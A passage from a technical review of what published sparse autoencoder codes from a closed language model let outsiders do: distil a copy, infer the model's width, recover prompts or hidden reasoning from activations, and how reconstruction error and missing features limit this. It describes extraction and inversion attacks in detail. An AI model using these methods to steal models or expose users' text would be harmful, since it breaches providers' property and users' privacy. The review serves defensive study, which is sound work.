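Two models with the same architecture have residual streams of the same width, so an SAE trained on one can take the other's activations as input. The student and teacher in the experiments above also shared starting weights, which was a bigger advantage. Most directions therefore kept roughly their old meaning, and the encoder still worked after fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that their frozen SAE explained 94.7% of the variance on TRACE text before Vicuna learned the tasks and 90.3% after it had learned all eight.

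Even when the student and teacher share an architecture, the SAE has to suit the text. Ning and colleagues found that public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B explained only about 57% of the variance on their data, so they trained their own.

An outsider facing a closed model usually has none of these advantages. Their student has different weights and probably a different width, so it needs a learned map before it can use the teacher's encoder. The student also starts far from the teacher, whereas SAE-FD and *BLOCK-EM* start with a feature loss of zero. Peng and colleagues note that their method can't be used on closed models because it needs direct access to weights and activations.

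The exception is a closed model that a company built by fine-tuning an open one. An outsider can use the same open model as the student, which gives it the same width as the closed model and nearly the same feature directions. If the provider also computes its codes with a public SAE, the outsider already has the encoder and decoder, so the provider gains no protection by withholding them. Published codes would then show, token by token, how the private fine-tuning changed the features. Results like those of SAE-FD are most likely to carry over to copying in this case, and researchers could test this entirely with open models.

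## How much feature activations reveal compared with raw activations

A provider that wants auditors to see inside a closed model can publish SAE codes or the raw activations they are computed from. The codes are much smaller, but whether they are also safer to publish depends on what an outsider wants: a better student, the teacher's size and internal geometry, the text that produced the activations, or data for building other tools such as probes and new dictionaries.

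The examples below use a residual stream with 4,096 entries, as in Llama 3.1 8B, and a dictionary of 32,768 features with 64 active on each token. At 16 bits per entry, a raw activation takes 65,536 bits. Recording which features are active, with 8 bits for the strength of each, takes about 1,176 bits, or about 56 times fewer.

### Working back from a code to the activation

An outsider with the encoder knows how the provider computed each strength. For every active feature $j$, with encoder direction $w_j$,

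$$w_j \cdot (x - b) = z_j$$

This gives 64 equations for 4,096 unknown entries, so 4,032 dimensions stay undetermined. The inactive features narrow them down a little, because none of their scores can be higher than the smallest active strength, $\tau$:

$$w_j \cdot (x - b) \le \tau$$

There are 32,704 of these inequalities. Each rules out some possible activations, but none gives an exact value.

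In the earlier hand-worked example, the code has French text at 3.0 and legal language at 2.0. The equations give 3 for the activation's first entry and −2 for its third. The score for a question is the second entry, the score for quoted speech is its negative, and neither score can exceed 2. So the code shows only that the second entry, which is actually 0.2, lies between −2 and 2.

Counting undetermined dimensions overstates how much information is lost. In this example, the feature activations leave one of the three dimensions undetermined, but that dimension holds only 0.3% of the activation's squared length. TopK keeps the features with the highest scores, so the 64 equations in the larger case could also capture much of the variation between tokens.

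An outsider who has the decoder instead can compute only the SAE's reconstruction of the activation. Two raw activations with the same feature activations have the same reconstruction, so the decoder can't distinguish them. Someone with both the encoder and the decoder could start from the reconstruction and adjust it until it satisfies the encoder's equations and inequalities, which might recover a little of the reconstruction error.

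The indices of the active features, without their strengths, give no equations for $x - b$. Someone who also has the encoder can still tell that those 64 features had higher scores than all the others, which can narrow down the direction of $x - b$. The indices can't reveal its length, because doubling $x - b$ would double every score and leave the ranking unchanged.

Someone without the autoencoder's encoder or decoder matrix sees only 64 feature numbers per token, each with an activation strength. A student can learn to predict these, but the data doesn't show which vector in the original model's activation space each feature corresponds to.

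### The teacher's size and geometry

The number of entries in one raw activation reveals the width of the residual stream. A large collection of activations also reveals the directions in which they vary most and how close the activations of any two tokens are.

The width of the raw activation is surprisingly hard to recover from the codes. In the hand-worked example, the six scores before the cut-off always form three opposite pairs, so a matrix of them has rank 3, the width of the activation. The cut-off removes this pattern by setting the negative score in each pair to zero. Given enough tokens, a matrix of the codes has rank 6, which is the number of features in the dictionary, not the activation's width.

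Collecting more codes doesn't help either, because each new token adds 64 known strengths and 4,096 unknown entries, so the unknowns grow faster than the equations. The inequalities might allow a rough estimate of the width, but nobody seems to have tried this.

The rank method does work on a model's output scores, or logits. The model computes them by multiplying the last activation by the output matrix, so the logits from many prompts span only as many dimensions as the residual stream has. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues used this to recover the output matrices of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, up to an unknown linear map, for under $20. They found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. Finlayson and colleagues used the same property that year to estimate a width of about 4,096 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

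Providers have little public evidence on which defences against such attacks work in practice. In *From Models to Services*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of commercial model services and found that researchers test defences on real services less than half as often as they test attacks.

A provider that returns detailed logits may have already revealed the teacher's width, in which case releasing feature activations instead of raw activations doesn't keep it secret. Knowing the width alone also does little to improve a student. Feature activations do reveal how often each of the teacher's features fires and which ones fire together. Someone with raw activations would have to train an SAE to learn this.

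### Why less information can be easier to learn from

Processing can't add information, so the raw activation contains at least as much information as the code, and the code at least as much as the indices. Attribution scores can't be ranked this way because they also depend on the teacher's later layers.

Raw activations are therefore at least as useful as the provider's feature activations to someone with enough data and compute to train a good SAE. The feature activations could be more useful to someone who has only a few raw activations.

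The order also doesn't show how quickly a student learns from each signal. *Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (Gupta and Karmalkar, 2025) gives an example using a puzzle called sparse parity. Each input is a list of 100 values, all 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of six of them. The student has to work out which six from about 1.2 billion possibilities, so about 31 answers contain enough information in principle to identify them. Yet a small network trained only on a teacher's output hadn't learned the task after two million examples.

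The student did learn when it first trained on a random projection of the teacher's hidden layer, a shorter list of randomly weighted sums of the layer's values. The teacher had 50,000 hidden units and the student had 100, so the projection discarded most of the detail. But the sums still tended to correlate more strongly with the six relevant inputs than with the others, and the student's gradients reflected this. That left only the 64 subsets of those six inputs to search.

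For two-layer networks, Gupta and Karmalkar proved how the number of training examples grows with the number of inputs, $d$, and the number that matter, $m$:

$$\text{with projection: } 2^{O(m)} \cdot \mathrm{poly}(d) \qquad \text{output only: at least of order } d^{\,m-1}$$

The second figure assumes a sufficiently accurate teacher. The theorem compares a projected hidden layer with the teacher's output, so it doesn't show whether the full hidden layer would work even better.

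For language models, the direct comparisons between feature activations and raw activations are weak. Feature activations outperformed raw activations as training targets in both CoCoMix and SAE-FD, but both comparisons changed more than the target. The results make it plausible that feature activations are an easier target, but they don't show how much easier.

### Recovering the text

Someone training a student model usually supplies the prompts and already has the text. Being able to recover text from activations is a problem when the activations come from other people's conversations, or when the provider hides part of the text, such as a system prompt or the model's written reasoning. An outsider who recovered hidden reasoning could train a student on it directly, which might help the student more than training on the feature activations.

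Raw activations offer almost no protection for the prompt, because in principle the vector at the last token identifies all of it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for standard transformers with random starting weights and ordinary training, two different prompts almost never give the same activation at the last token. There were no exceptions in about five billion comparisons on real models.

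The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from a model's activations, one token at a time. It needs the model's weights and the activations at every position. For each position, it runs candidate tokens through the model until one produces the matching activation. On GPT-2, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in an average of 28 seconds.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search on GPT-2's last layer and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. Its errors were mostly on common function words, and it recovered content words almost perfectly. An imperfect attack of this kind would still expose what a conversation was about.

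An attacker can recover much of a prompt from a model's activations without having the model's weights. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) considered an auditor who secretly saves the activations they are allowed to inspect. The auditor sends their own texts to the model, records the activations and trains a second model to translate activations back into text. For prompts of about 1,000 tokens, the recovered tokens scored 81.6 out of 100 on F1, a measure of overlap with the original. Another of their attacks, which does use the weights, scored 86.88 on a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens, using activations from the middle of Llama 3 8B. None of the four defences they tested, which included rounding and added noise, stopped the attack that works without weights unless it also made the model much less useful.

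Even a single vector for a whole text can be enough to recover the text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried to recover texts from the output of commercial embedding models, which turn each text into one vector for search. From OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small vectors, they recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring case and surrounding spaces. The standard method needs about five million pairs of texts and vectors for each target model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) describes a method that works across embedding models without needing these pairs for each one.

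Nobody seems to have published a test of recovering text from a language model's SAE codes, but SIPIT's search should work on them if the outsider has the encoder and the model's weights. The outsider would run each candidate token through the model and the encoder, then compare codes instead of activations. Two different tokens would almost never give the same 64 strengths. Outsiders rarely have a closed model's weights, but if a company built its model by fine-tuning an open one, the open weights might be close enough. Dong and colleagues use open models as stand-ins in this way.

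Decoding the feature activations first is less certain to work. Nikolaou and colleagues guarantee recovery from a distorted activation only if the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. An SAE that explains 99% of the variance typically has a reconstruction error of about a tenth of the activation's distance from the mean. The guarantee would then hold only if every pair of candidate tokens produced activations more than about a fifth of that distance apart, and the activations for similar words may well be closer. The attack could still succeed on most tokens, because the guarantee covers the worst case.

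The closest experiment on sparse signals is in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (Hoefler, Mueller and Samek, 2026), which studied image classifiers that run partly on a user's device and partly on a server. The device sends only the strongest 5% of its activations, and the attacker trains a network to rebuild the image from them. The positions of these activations correspond to feature indices, and their values to feature strengths. For natural images, the table gives the structural similarity between the rebuilt image and the original, where 1 is identical. For faces, it gives how often the first guess from the rebuilt image was the right person out of 211.

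| What the attacker sees | Similarity, natural images | Right person, faces |
|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.559 | 38.4% |
| Positions and values | 0.435 | 24.9% |
| Positions only | 0.428 | 24.5% |
| Values at random positions | 0.145 | 1.1% |
| Random positions | 0.142 | 0.6% |

Removing the values and keeping only the positions made almost no difference. The positions kept about 69% of the full activation's similarity score, measured from the random baseline, at 1/56 of its size. If SAE codes behave the same way, a provider that publishes feature indices but withholds their strengths does very little to protect its users' privacy.

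However, positions in an image layer also show where something is in the picture, and the SAE in these examples has only 0.2% of its features active instead of 5%. The choice of attack also made a large difference. Given only the positions for the face images, an attack that used the model's weights to search for a matching image reached a similarity of 0.076, while the trained network reached 0.751. A provider that tried only the first attack could easily conclude that its codes were safe.

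The seq2feature result also suggests that codes would reveal text, because features that depend mainly on which words are present should reveal many of those words.

### What sixteen concepts can carry

*Predictive Concept Decoders*, published by the research lab Transluce in December 2025, tests how much information a very short code can hold. The experiment splits 48-token passages of web text into three equal parts. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reads the first two. For each token in the middle part, an encoder turns Llama's activation into 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A second copy of Llama, adapted with LoRA, receives these concepts in place of the middle text and predicts the last part.

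The encoder's output has the same format as an SAE code with $k = 16$. With 8-bit strengths, it would take about 324 bits per token, roughly 200 times less than the raw activation. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, but this encoder learns alongside the second model and keeps whatever helps that model predict the text. The second model's predictions improved steadily as training increased to 144 million tokens.

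Transluce then trained the second model to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, and tested it on gender and age, which the training questions did not cover. When the earlier training had used at least 36 million tokens, the model was about as accurate as LatentQA, a similar system that reads raw activations. A version with an ordinary SAE as its frozen encoder did poorly.

A short code can match raw activations on a task if someone designs the code with such tasks in mind. Outsiders can train an encoder for any purpose on raw activations, but published codes limit them to the information that the provider's dictionary kept. They can still build classifiers from the listed features, as Stammer and colleagues did, but they can't train a probe for a property that the codes omit. A new SAE trained on decoded codes would mostly recover the provider's own features, because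 each decoded activation is a sum of 64 of them.

Sixteen concepts were sometimes too few. In one test, a prompt used a story told by three characters to trick Llama into giving dangerous instructions, and the second model had to report what Llama was about to do. The second model succeeded more than three times as often when given raw activations instead of concepts, even though it had trained only on concepts. But in another test, where the dangerous request was part of a dream, the 16-concept version did best, at 50%, while every other method scored below 30%.

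The experiment measures how useful concepts are to a reader model, not how easily a student could learn to predict them. The reader also started as a copy of the model it was reading, and an outsider studying a closed model wouldn't have such a copy. But the concepts strengthen the case that codes reveal text, because several respond to particular words, such as "purse" and "handbag" or the name Luis.

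### Other signals of the same size

If codes are easy to learn from, the cause could be their sparsity or just that they summarize an activation compactly. A provider could compress activations in other ways, and a fair comparison would give each method the same 1,176 bits per token.

Rounding each entry to even a single bit still takes 4,096 bits, so this method would also have to drop about 71% of the entries. Rounding alone also leaves the width visible.

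**Principal components.** These are the fixed directions along which activations vary most. The budget allows 147 of them at 8 bits each.

With the same budget, a random projection can keep 147 randomly weighted sums of an activation's entries. Before rounding, these sums typically preserve the distance between two activations to within about 6%, so they reveal more of the activations' geometry than a sparse code does.

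Principal components describe every token with the same 147 directions. An SAE selects 64 of 32,768 directions separately for each token and uses 664 of its 1,176 bits to identify them. Selecting directions for each token should help with rare topics, because a direction that matters on one token in a million adds too little variance to be among the top 147 principal components.

Nobody seems to have compared these signals as training targets at equal size. The best evidence on the alternatives comes from Gupta and Karmalkar, who also tested random projections on BERT, a model that fills in missing words. The teacher's activations had 768 entries and the student's had 256, but both models had the same number of layers, as the method requires. The student trained on projections of four teacher layers, one after another, and then on the teacher's output. After 24,000 training steps on Wikipedia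 text, it was clearly more accurate than a student trained only on the output.

Random projections are dense and uninterpretable, so neither sparsity nor interpretable features can explain that improvement. A provider therefore shouldn't treat an activation randomly projected to fewer dimensions as safe just because its entries have no meaning.

Other results also suggest that sparsity matters less than which information a signal keeps. Both encoders in *Predictive Concept Decoders* produced sparse codes, but only the one trained for prediction worked well. In Faber and colleagues' forgetting experiments, SAE directions were at best slightly better than random ones on two image datasets. Hoefler and colleagues compared the privacy of signals that left the classifier about equally accurate. Positions alone gave a similarity of 0.481, compared with 0.538 for full activations rounded to four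 bits per entry, so sparsity helped only slightly.

### Copying models through explanations

Research on model extraction offers an older precedent. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) defines model extraction as replicating a proprietary model with a limited number of queries. Many services explain their decisions, for example by showing which parts of an image or which details of a loan application mattered most, and these explanations can also help someone copy the model.

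If a linear model's output is a weighted sum of 4,096 inputs, each prediction gives an outsider one equation, so recovering all the weights takes 4,096 queries. An explanation that gives the output's gradient with respect to each input reveals every weight in one query. Real models aren't linear, so the saving is smaller.

*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviewed 57 studies and found this effect repeatedly. Gradient explanations reduced the number of queries an attacker needed to copy a model. Counterfactuals, which show how an input would have to change for the decision to change, also reduced it because they reveal the decision boundary. In one attack, matching the original's explanations as well as its predictions made the copy more accurate. This closely resembles adding a feature loss to ordinary distillation.

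Research on using explanations to extract models applies only loosely to SAE codes. In that research, a feature usually means an input, such as a pixel or a person's income. None of the explanation methods that Allana and colleagues list for extraction exposes a language model's internal features.

The evidence from the earlier attacks applies most directly to attribution scores. Dividing a feature's attribution score by its strength gives the gradient of the output with respect to that feature, the same kind of information that made those attacks more efficient. Together with CoCoMix's gain from attribution, this suggests that attribution scores could help an outsider more than their extra 512 bits per token implies.

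### The signals side by side

The sizes in this table are for the 4,096-entry example. The indices are stored as a set, and each strength, attribution score, component or projected value takes 8 bits.

| Signal | Bits per token | Help to a student | Size and geometry | Text recovery | Reuse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activation | 65,536 | Large in some tests, harmful in others | Width and full geometry | Nearly complete | Any probe or new dictionary | Strong for text, mixed for students |
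| Code | 1,176 | Probably modest | Feature frequencies, but not width | Probably high | Classifiers built on listed features | Thin for students, indirect for text |
| Indices only | 664 | Probably slightly less than the full code | Feature frequencies, but not width | Probably close to the full code | Simpler classifiers | Thin for students, images only for text |
| Code with attribution scores | 1,688 | Probably the most of any code | Also shows which features affect the output | At least as high as the code | Also useful for studying causes | One small language-model experiment, plus older work on explanations |
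| One-bit rounding | 4,096 | Unknown | Width and approximate distances | Probably high | Many probes | Indirect |
| 147 principal components | 1,176 | Unknown | Main directions of variation | Unknown | Probes for common properties | None at this size |
| 147 random projections | 1,176 | Large on a puzzle, clear on BERT | Approximate distances | Unknown | Some probes | One paper with small models |

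## What reconstruction error and missing features take away

An SAE never captures the whole activation, and no dictionary holds every feature the teacher uses. These gaps might protect a provider's model, because an outsider who trains a student on the codes would be copying a damaged version of it. Whether they do depends on what the SAE misses and whether the student can learn it some other way.

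### How much is missing

Variance explained treats all directions in the activation alike, so a score of 90% can't show whether the missing tenth matters to the model. Splice-in loss can, because the teacher's later layers have to work from the rebuilt activation. Suppose the loss rises from 2.00 to 2.10 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Many papers turn this into a percentage called loss recovered. *Aligned Training* (2026) gives the usual definition, which is equivalent to

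$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{splice}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{teacher}}}$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after the tester sets the activation to zero. Zeroing wrecks the model, so $L_{\text{zero}}$ might be 10.00. The SAE then recovers 7.90 of 8.00 nats, or 98.75%.

This sounds nearly perfect, but 0.10 nats is a lot for a language model. Some of the loss is irreducible, because nobody can fully predict text. If that part is 1.50 nats, the reducible part rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Reducible loss falls very slowly with training compute, for example as compute to the power −0.05. At that rate, the rise is equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of

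$$\left(\frac{0.60}{0.50}\right)^{1/0.05} = 1.2^{20} \approx 38$$

With the SAE in place, the teacher predicts text about as well as a model trained with 2.6% of its compute. This is easy to miss in the loss recovered score, which measures the increase in loss from the SAE relative to the increase from ablating the activations entirely.

Gao and colleagues made this kind of estimate for GPT-4 in 2024. Splicing their 16-million-feature SAE into the model raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on the loss-recovered metric. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and more recent figures come from open models and usually aren't converted to compute.

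Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* gives the scores of a widely used SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The model's loss is 2.94 normally, 3.05 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and 12.44 when the activation is zeroed. The SAE therefore recovers 99% of the loss, although it explains only 75% of the variance. Under the same assumptions as above, the rise of 0.11 nats is equivalent to about a fourfold cut in compute. This factor is much smaller than the 38 above because more of Gemma's loss is reducible, so the conversion depends heavily on a guess about the irreducible part.

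*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that for Qwen3-8B, training an SAE on 500 million tokens instead of 5 million, a hundredfold increase, raised loss recovered only from 98.4% to 98.9%.

An average over ordinary text can also hide the failure of a whole ability. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested SAEs on a model that handles both images and text. The SAEs recovered about as much loss as those for language-only models. But with an SAE spliced in at every token, the model answered multiple-choice questions about images at close to chance and stopped giving coherent responses. The paper suggests this happened because the SAE had trained mostly on image captions, which look very different from such questions.

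### A limit for anyone who has only the codes

Let $Y$ be the next token, drawn from the teacher's own probabilities, let $x$ be the raw activation at one position and let $z$ be its code. The best possible predictor that sees $x$ has an average loss of $H(Y \mid x)$, and the best one that sees only $z$ has $H(Y \mid z)$. The encoder computes $z$ from $x$, so the difference is

$$H(Y \mid z) - H(Y \mid x) = I(x; Y) - I(z; Y)$$

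The extra loss is the information about the output that the activation holds and the code lacks. A model of any size that receives only the code will incur it.

Suppose two equally common activations have the same code, but the teacher always writes "yes" after one and "no" after the other. The best a model that sees only the code can do is give each word a probability of one half, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If this happens on one token in a thousand, it adds 0.0007 nats to the average loss, which would be invisible in any of the scores above.

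Splice-in loss gives an upper bound on the gap, though measuring the gap exactly would require the best possible predictor from the codes. The teacher's later layers, run on reconstructed activations, are one predictor that uses the codes, so the best one must do at least as well. When tokens are sampled from the teacher's output distribution, the rise in loss equals the average KL divergence between the teacher's normal output and its output with the SAE spliced in. Neuronpedia lists 0.10 nats for the Gemma SAE.

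That ceiling applies to someone who has the codes at every position so far, because the later layers use attention to combine positions. It applies to the codes at a single position only if the SAE sits after the last attention layer. The real gap could be well below the ceiling, since the later layers were never trained on reconstructed activations and may handle them badly.

### Why the limit doesn't cap a student

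A student doesn't work from codes alone. It also reads the text, and the text determines the activation exactly, because the teacher computes one from the other. With $T$ for the text so far,

$$I(x; Y \mid T) = 0$$

Neither the raw activation nor the code adds information about the next token for a student that already has the text. Codes help the student only by hinting at what is worth computing from the text. When the dictionary lacks a feature, the student loses that hint, but it can still learn the same thing from the next-token loss, probably more slowly. Its final ability depends on its own size and training data. This is why CoCoMix students could surpass GPT-2 even though they trained on incomplete codes from it. Information missing from the codes does still limit classifiers that take only codes as input.

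Bad codes can also harm training. If an outsider trains a student to match rebuilt activations and gives that loss a high weight, the student learns the SAE's errors too. The naming loss causes a similar problem because it penalises the student for detecting something real that the SAE missed. An outsider with a poor dictionary would do better to give the feature loss a low weight or drop it late in training.

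### Error that follows a pattern

Much of an SAE's reconstruction error is systematic, so a student that misses it may lose more than random noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) showed this with SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear map from the raw activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. A second regression predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. SAEs therefore consistently fail to learn certain directions. Larger SAEs also mostly have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

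Widening the dictionary has limited effect. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues give the formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to the unexplained share of variance, where $n$ is the number of features:

$$0.186 + 2.708\,n^{-0.317}$$

This comes to 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for a million. It never falls below 18.6%, although that floor is an extrapolation beyond any SAE they tested. The formula Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 SAEs has a similar floor. With 128 active features, it gives 23% for a dictionary of 16.8 million features and about 18% for an unlimited number.

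Training an SAE on a narrower domain can reduce reconstruction error where a wider dictionary doesn't. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs for Gemma 2 9B trained only on clinical text left smaller errors on such text than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs did, and that a linear map could predict less of the remaining error. They had apparently learned features that the general SAEs lacked. A provider that builds a specialised SAE to help auditors in one field would therefore also give outsiders better hints about that field.

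One explanation for the reconstruction error is that the activations have a dense component, meaning many directions that are each slightly active on most tokens. A sparse code leaves these out because it uses only a few features per token. But a student has many chances in ordinary text to learn anything that appears on most tokens, so this part of the error probably does it little harm.

### Rare features

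SAE training tends to leave out rare features, even ones that matter when they are active. If a feature is active on one token in a million and accounts for 5% of the activation's variance on those tokens, omitting it lowers overall variance explained by only 0.000005 percentage points. Using the same dictionary entry to describe a common topic in slightly finer detail reduces reconstruction error more.

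The clearest test used artificial data, where the true features are known. According to Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 directions, then trained SAEs with 3,200 features. When some directions appeared far more often than others, as topics do in real text, two common types of SAE explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. No SAE design recovered more than 43%. The artificial directions were independent, unlike concepts in language, so these percentages may not apply to real models.

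Real models show the same tendency. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work on groups of features, such as cities and chemical elements, which found that how often something occurs predicts whether an SAE learns it. Shi and colleagues also cover work by Leask and colleagues, who took the features that a small SAE lacked from a larger one and added them to it, which cut the small SAE's squared error by about 10%.

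Public dictionaries are still small by this standard. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a recent suite of SAEs for Qwen models, has about 80,000 features per layer for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, roughly 200 times fewer than OpenAI's largest dictionary for GPT-4. Knowledge about an obscure disease or a little-used programming library could easily have no feature of its own.

Many of the rare features missing from a dictionary may be unimportant. According to Shi and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues compared SAEs from independent training runs and found that the features that failed to reappear mostly fired on rare surface patterns and had weak effects on the model's predictions. The stable features carried most of the useful signal.

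When a missing feature represents real knowledge, the student has the least chance of making up for it, because a topic too rare for the SAE to learn is also rare in the student's training text. A strong teacher's hints would be most valuable on these topics, so dictionary incompleteness may protect a provider more than one would expect from average error scores. This is an inference from how SAEs train, since the published tests evaluate SAEs without training a student on their features.

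### Absorption and splitting

Some faults leave the information in the code but make it harder to learn from. In absorption, a general feature fails to activate when a more specific one is active. In the main study, which Shi and colleagues summarise, Chanin and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responded to words beginning with S but not to "short", which had its own feature. Average absorption rates reached about 35% across many SAEs, though the test covered only the first letters of words.

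The sparsity penalty encourages an SAE to fold a general feature into a more specific one. Suppose a contract feature is active only when a legal-language feature is also active, each at strength 1. Using both features gives a total strength of 2. But the SAE can add the legal-language direction to the contract feature's own direction and leave the legal-language feature off in text about contracts, which gives the same reconstruction with a total strength of 1.

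More training can make absorption worse. In the Qwen3-8B tests, the absorption score rose from 2.6% to 12.0% as the training data grew from 5 million to 500 million tokens, while the share of loss recovered improved slightly. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found that Matryoshka SAEs, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, reduce absorption but remain prone to a softer form. In this form, a general feature stays on but weakens as the specific one gets stronger. They studied SAEs for image models, so the softer form may be more or less common in language models.

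Absorption does not affect an outsider who decodes the codes first, because the rebuilt activation is the same. But if a contract feature absorbs a legal-language feature, the naming loss would penalise the student for identifying contracts as legal language. The student would have to learn a general concept with a list of arbitrary exceptions.

Splitting spreads one concept over several features. Makelov and colleagues (also covered by Shi and colleagues) found that GPT-2's representation of a name's position in a sentence, a two-way distinction, was divided among at least ten features that fired on mostly separate sets of prompts. A student trained on these features as labels would get perhaps a tenth as many examples of each as it would if a single feature covered the distinction, with no sign that they belong together. Narrow dictionaries have the opposite problem, called hedging. They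 merge concepts that often occur together, so the labels can't teach a student to tell them apart.

Even perfect reconstruction doesn't determine which features a student would get. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that when activations all lie along one line, infinitely many TopK SAEs reconstruct them without error, and two such SAEs can use sets of directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. One provider's labels could therefore be much easier to learn than another's, even if their models are identical and their SAEs are equally accurate.

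### Concepts that need more than one direction

An SAE gives each feature a single direction, but models represent some concepts along a curve. Earlier work found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found similar curves in Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures and colours. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's answers changed smoothly, so the curve affects what the model writes.

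A few directions could span such a curve, but the SAEs covered it with many overlapping features, each responding to one stretch. Bhalla and colleagues point out that if the reconstruction is good, the codes must still preserve the geometry, only in a fragmented form. A student that matches decoded activations would therefore learn that Thursday is close to Friday. The naming loss penalizes confusing Thursday with Friday as much as confusing it with French text.

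The provider's choice of SAE also affects which concepts go missing. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that ReLU SAEs have trouble with concepts that no flat boundary can separate from the rest. TopK SAEs handle some of these, but they do poorly when concepts need different numbers of dimensions, because they allow the same number of active features on every token. An outsider with codes from both types might be able to use each to fill some of the gaps in the other.

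Losing concepts that extend over many tokens is more serious. An ordinary SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation at each token, which favors features that describe words and formatting. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) compared such SAEs with ones trained on the average activation over passages of 32 to 512 tokens, all at the same layer of Qwen3.5-9B. In a random sample of 1,000 features from an ordinary SAE, 17.2% tracked a high-level concept, compared with 34.8% for the best passage-level SAE.

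They also tested whether features could detect backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. After they removed giveaway words such as "wait", the ordinary SAEs detected less than 5% of cases and the passage-level SAE detected 66%. Both kinds of SAE took the same activations as input, so the information was present but hard to find in the ordinary features. A student trained on ordinary codes would get many hints about wording but few about changes of plan, which would probably matter more to an outsider copying a reasoning model. A classifier trained on the whole code might still detect more cases than these features did.

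### What probes can read from codes

If probes predict a property less accurately from SAE codes than from raw activations, the SAE has either discarded information about that property or made it harder to read.

Chess models allow the cleanest comparison because the position on the board is known exactly. Shi and colleagues report results from Karvonen and colleagues, who trained SAEs on a model that had learned chess from lists of moves. Coverage measures how well single features identify facts about the board. Board reconstruction rebuilds the position by combining the features that are rarely wrong.

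| Source of the information | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes on raw activations | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Best SAE features | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE features from an untrained model | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Together, the features preserve most of the board state, even though single features often fail to capture it. The SAEs did worst on strategic concepts, some of which were also less clear in the raw activations. The scores depend on the rule for combining features, so a better rule might close part of the gap.

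For language models, the evidence conflicts. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose study is also covered in Shi and colleagues' survey, compared probes on SAE codes with ordinary probes under four difficult conditions: scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. On average, the probes on codes performed worse in all four. Adding SAE features to a set of ordinary probes didn't reliably help either.

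Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, got the opposite result on safety-related tasks such as detecting toxic text. Classifiers on SAE features beat classifiers on raw activations and on word counts. Recording only whether each feature was active, and not how strongly, didn't hurt performance and sometimes improved it.

Differences in the tasks and in how each group combined features over a text may explain much of the disagreement. Gallifant and colleagues found that the method of combining features matters a lot. Together, the two studies suggest that codes preserve broad categories such as toxicity very well but are less dependable for an arbitrary property. The result with on/off features also means that withholding feature strengths would do little to hide these categories.

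### Choosing which information survives

Two SAEs with the same reconstruction error and the same number of active features can lose different information. Deshpande proved this in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) and then tried to control what is lost.

Squared error makes an SAE concentrate on directions with high variance. Suppose one direction has a variance of 100 and another a variance of 1. Dropping the first costs 100 times as much squared error. But a probe can read both directions, since it can multiply a quiet signal by a large weight. Deshpande measures the cost to probes instead. For a direction with variance $v$ and a probe whose penalty on large weights has strength $\lambda$, the cost of dropping the direction is

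$$\left(\frac{v}{v + \lambda}\right)^2$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is 0.98 for the loud direction and 0.25 for the quiet one, so the ratio is about 4 instead of 100. A decoder-preserving SAE adds a penalty of this kind to its training, comparing the predictions of linear probes fitted to the original activations with those of probes fitted to the reconstructed ones.

On GPT-2, the method reduced the disagreement between the two sets of probes by 10.6% to 11.4% across three runs, with slightly lower reconstruction error. About two-thirds of randomly chosen readouts improved noticeably, and roughly 9% got worse.

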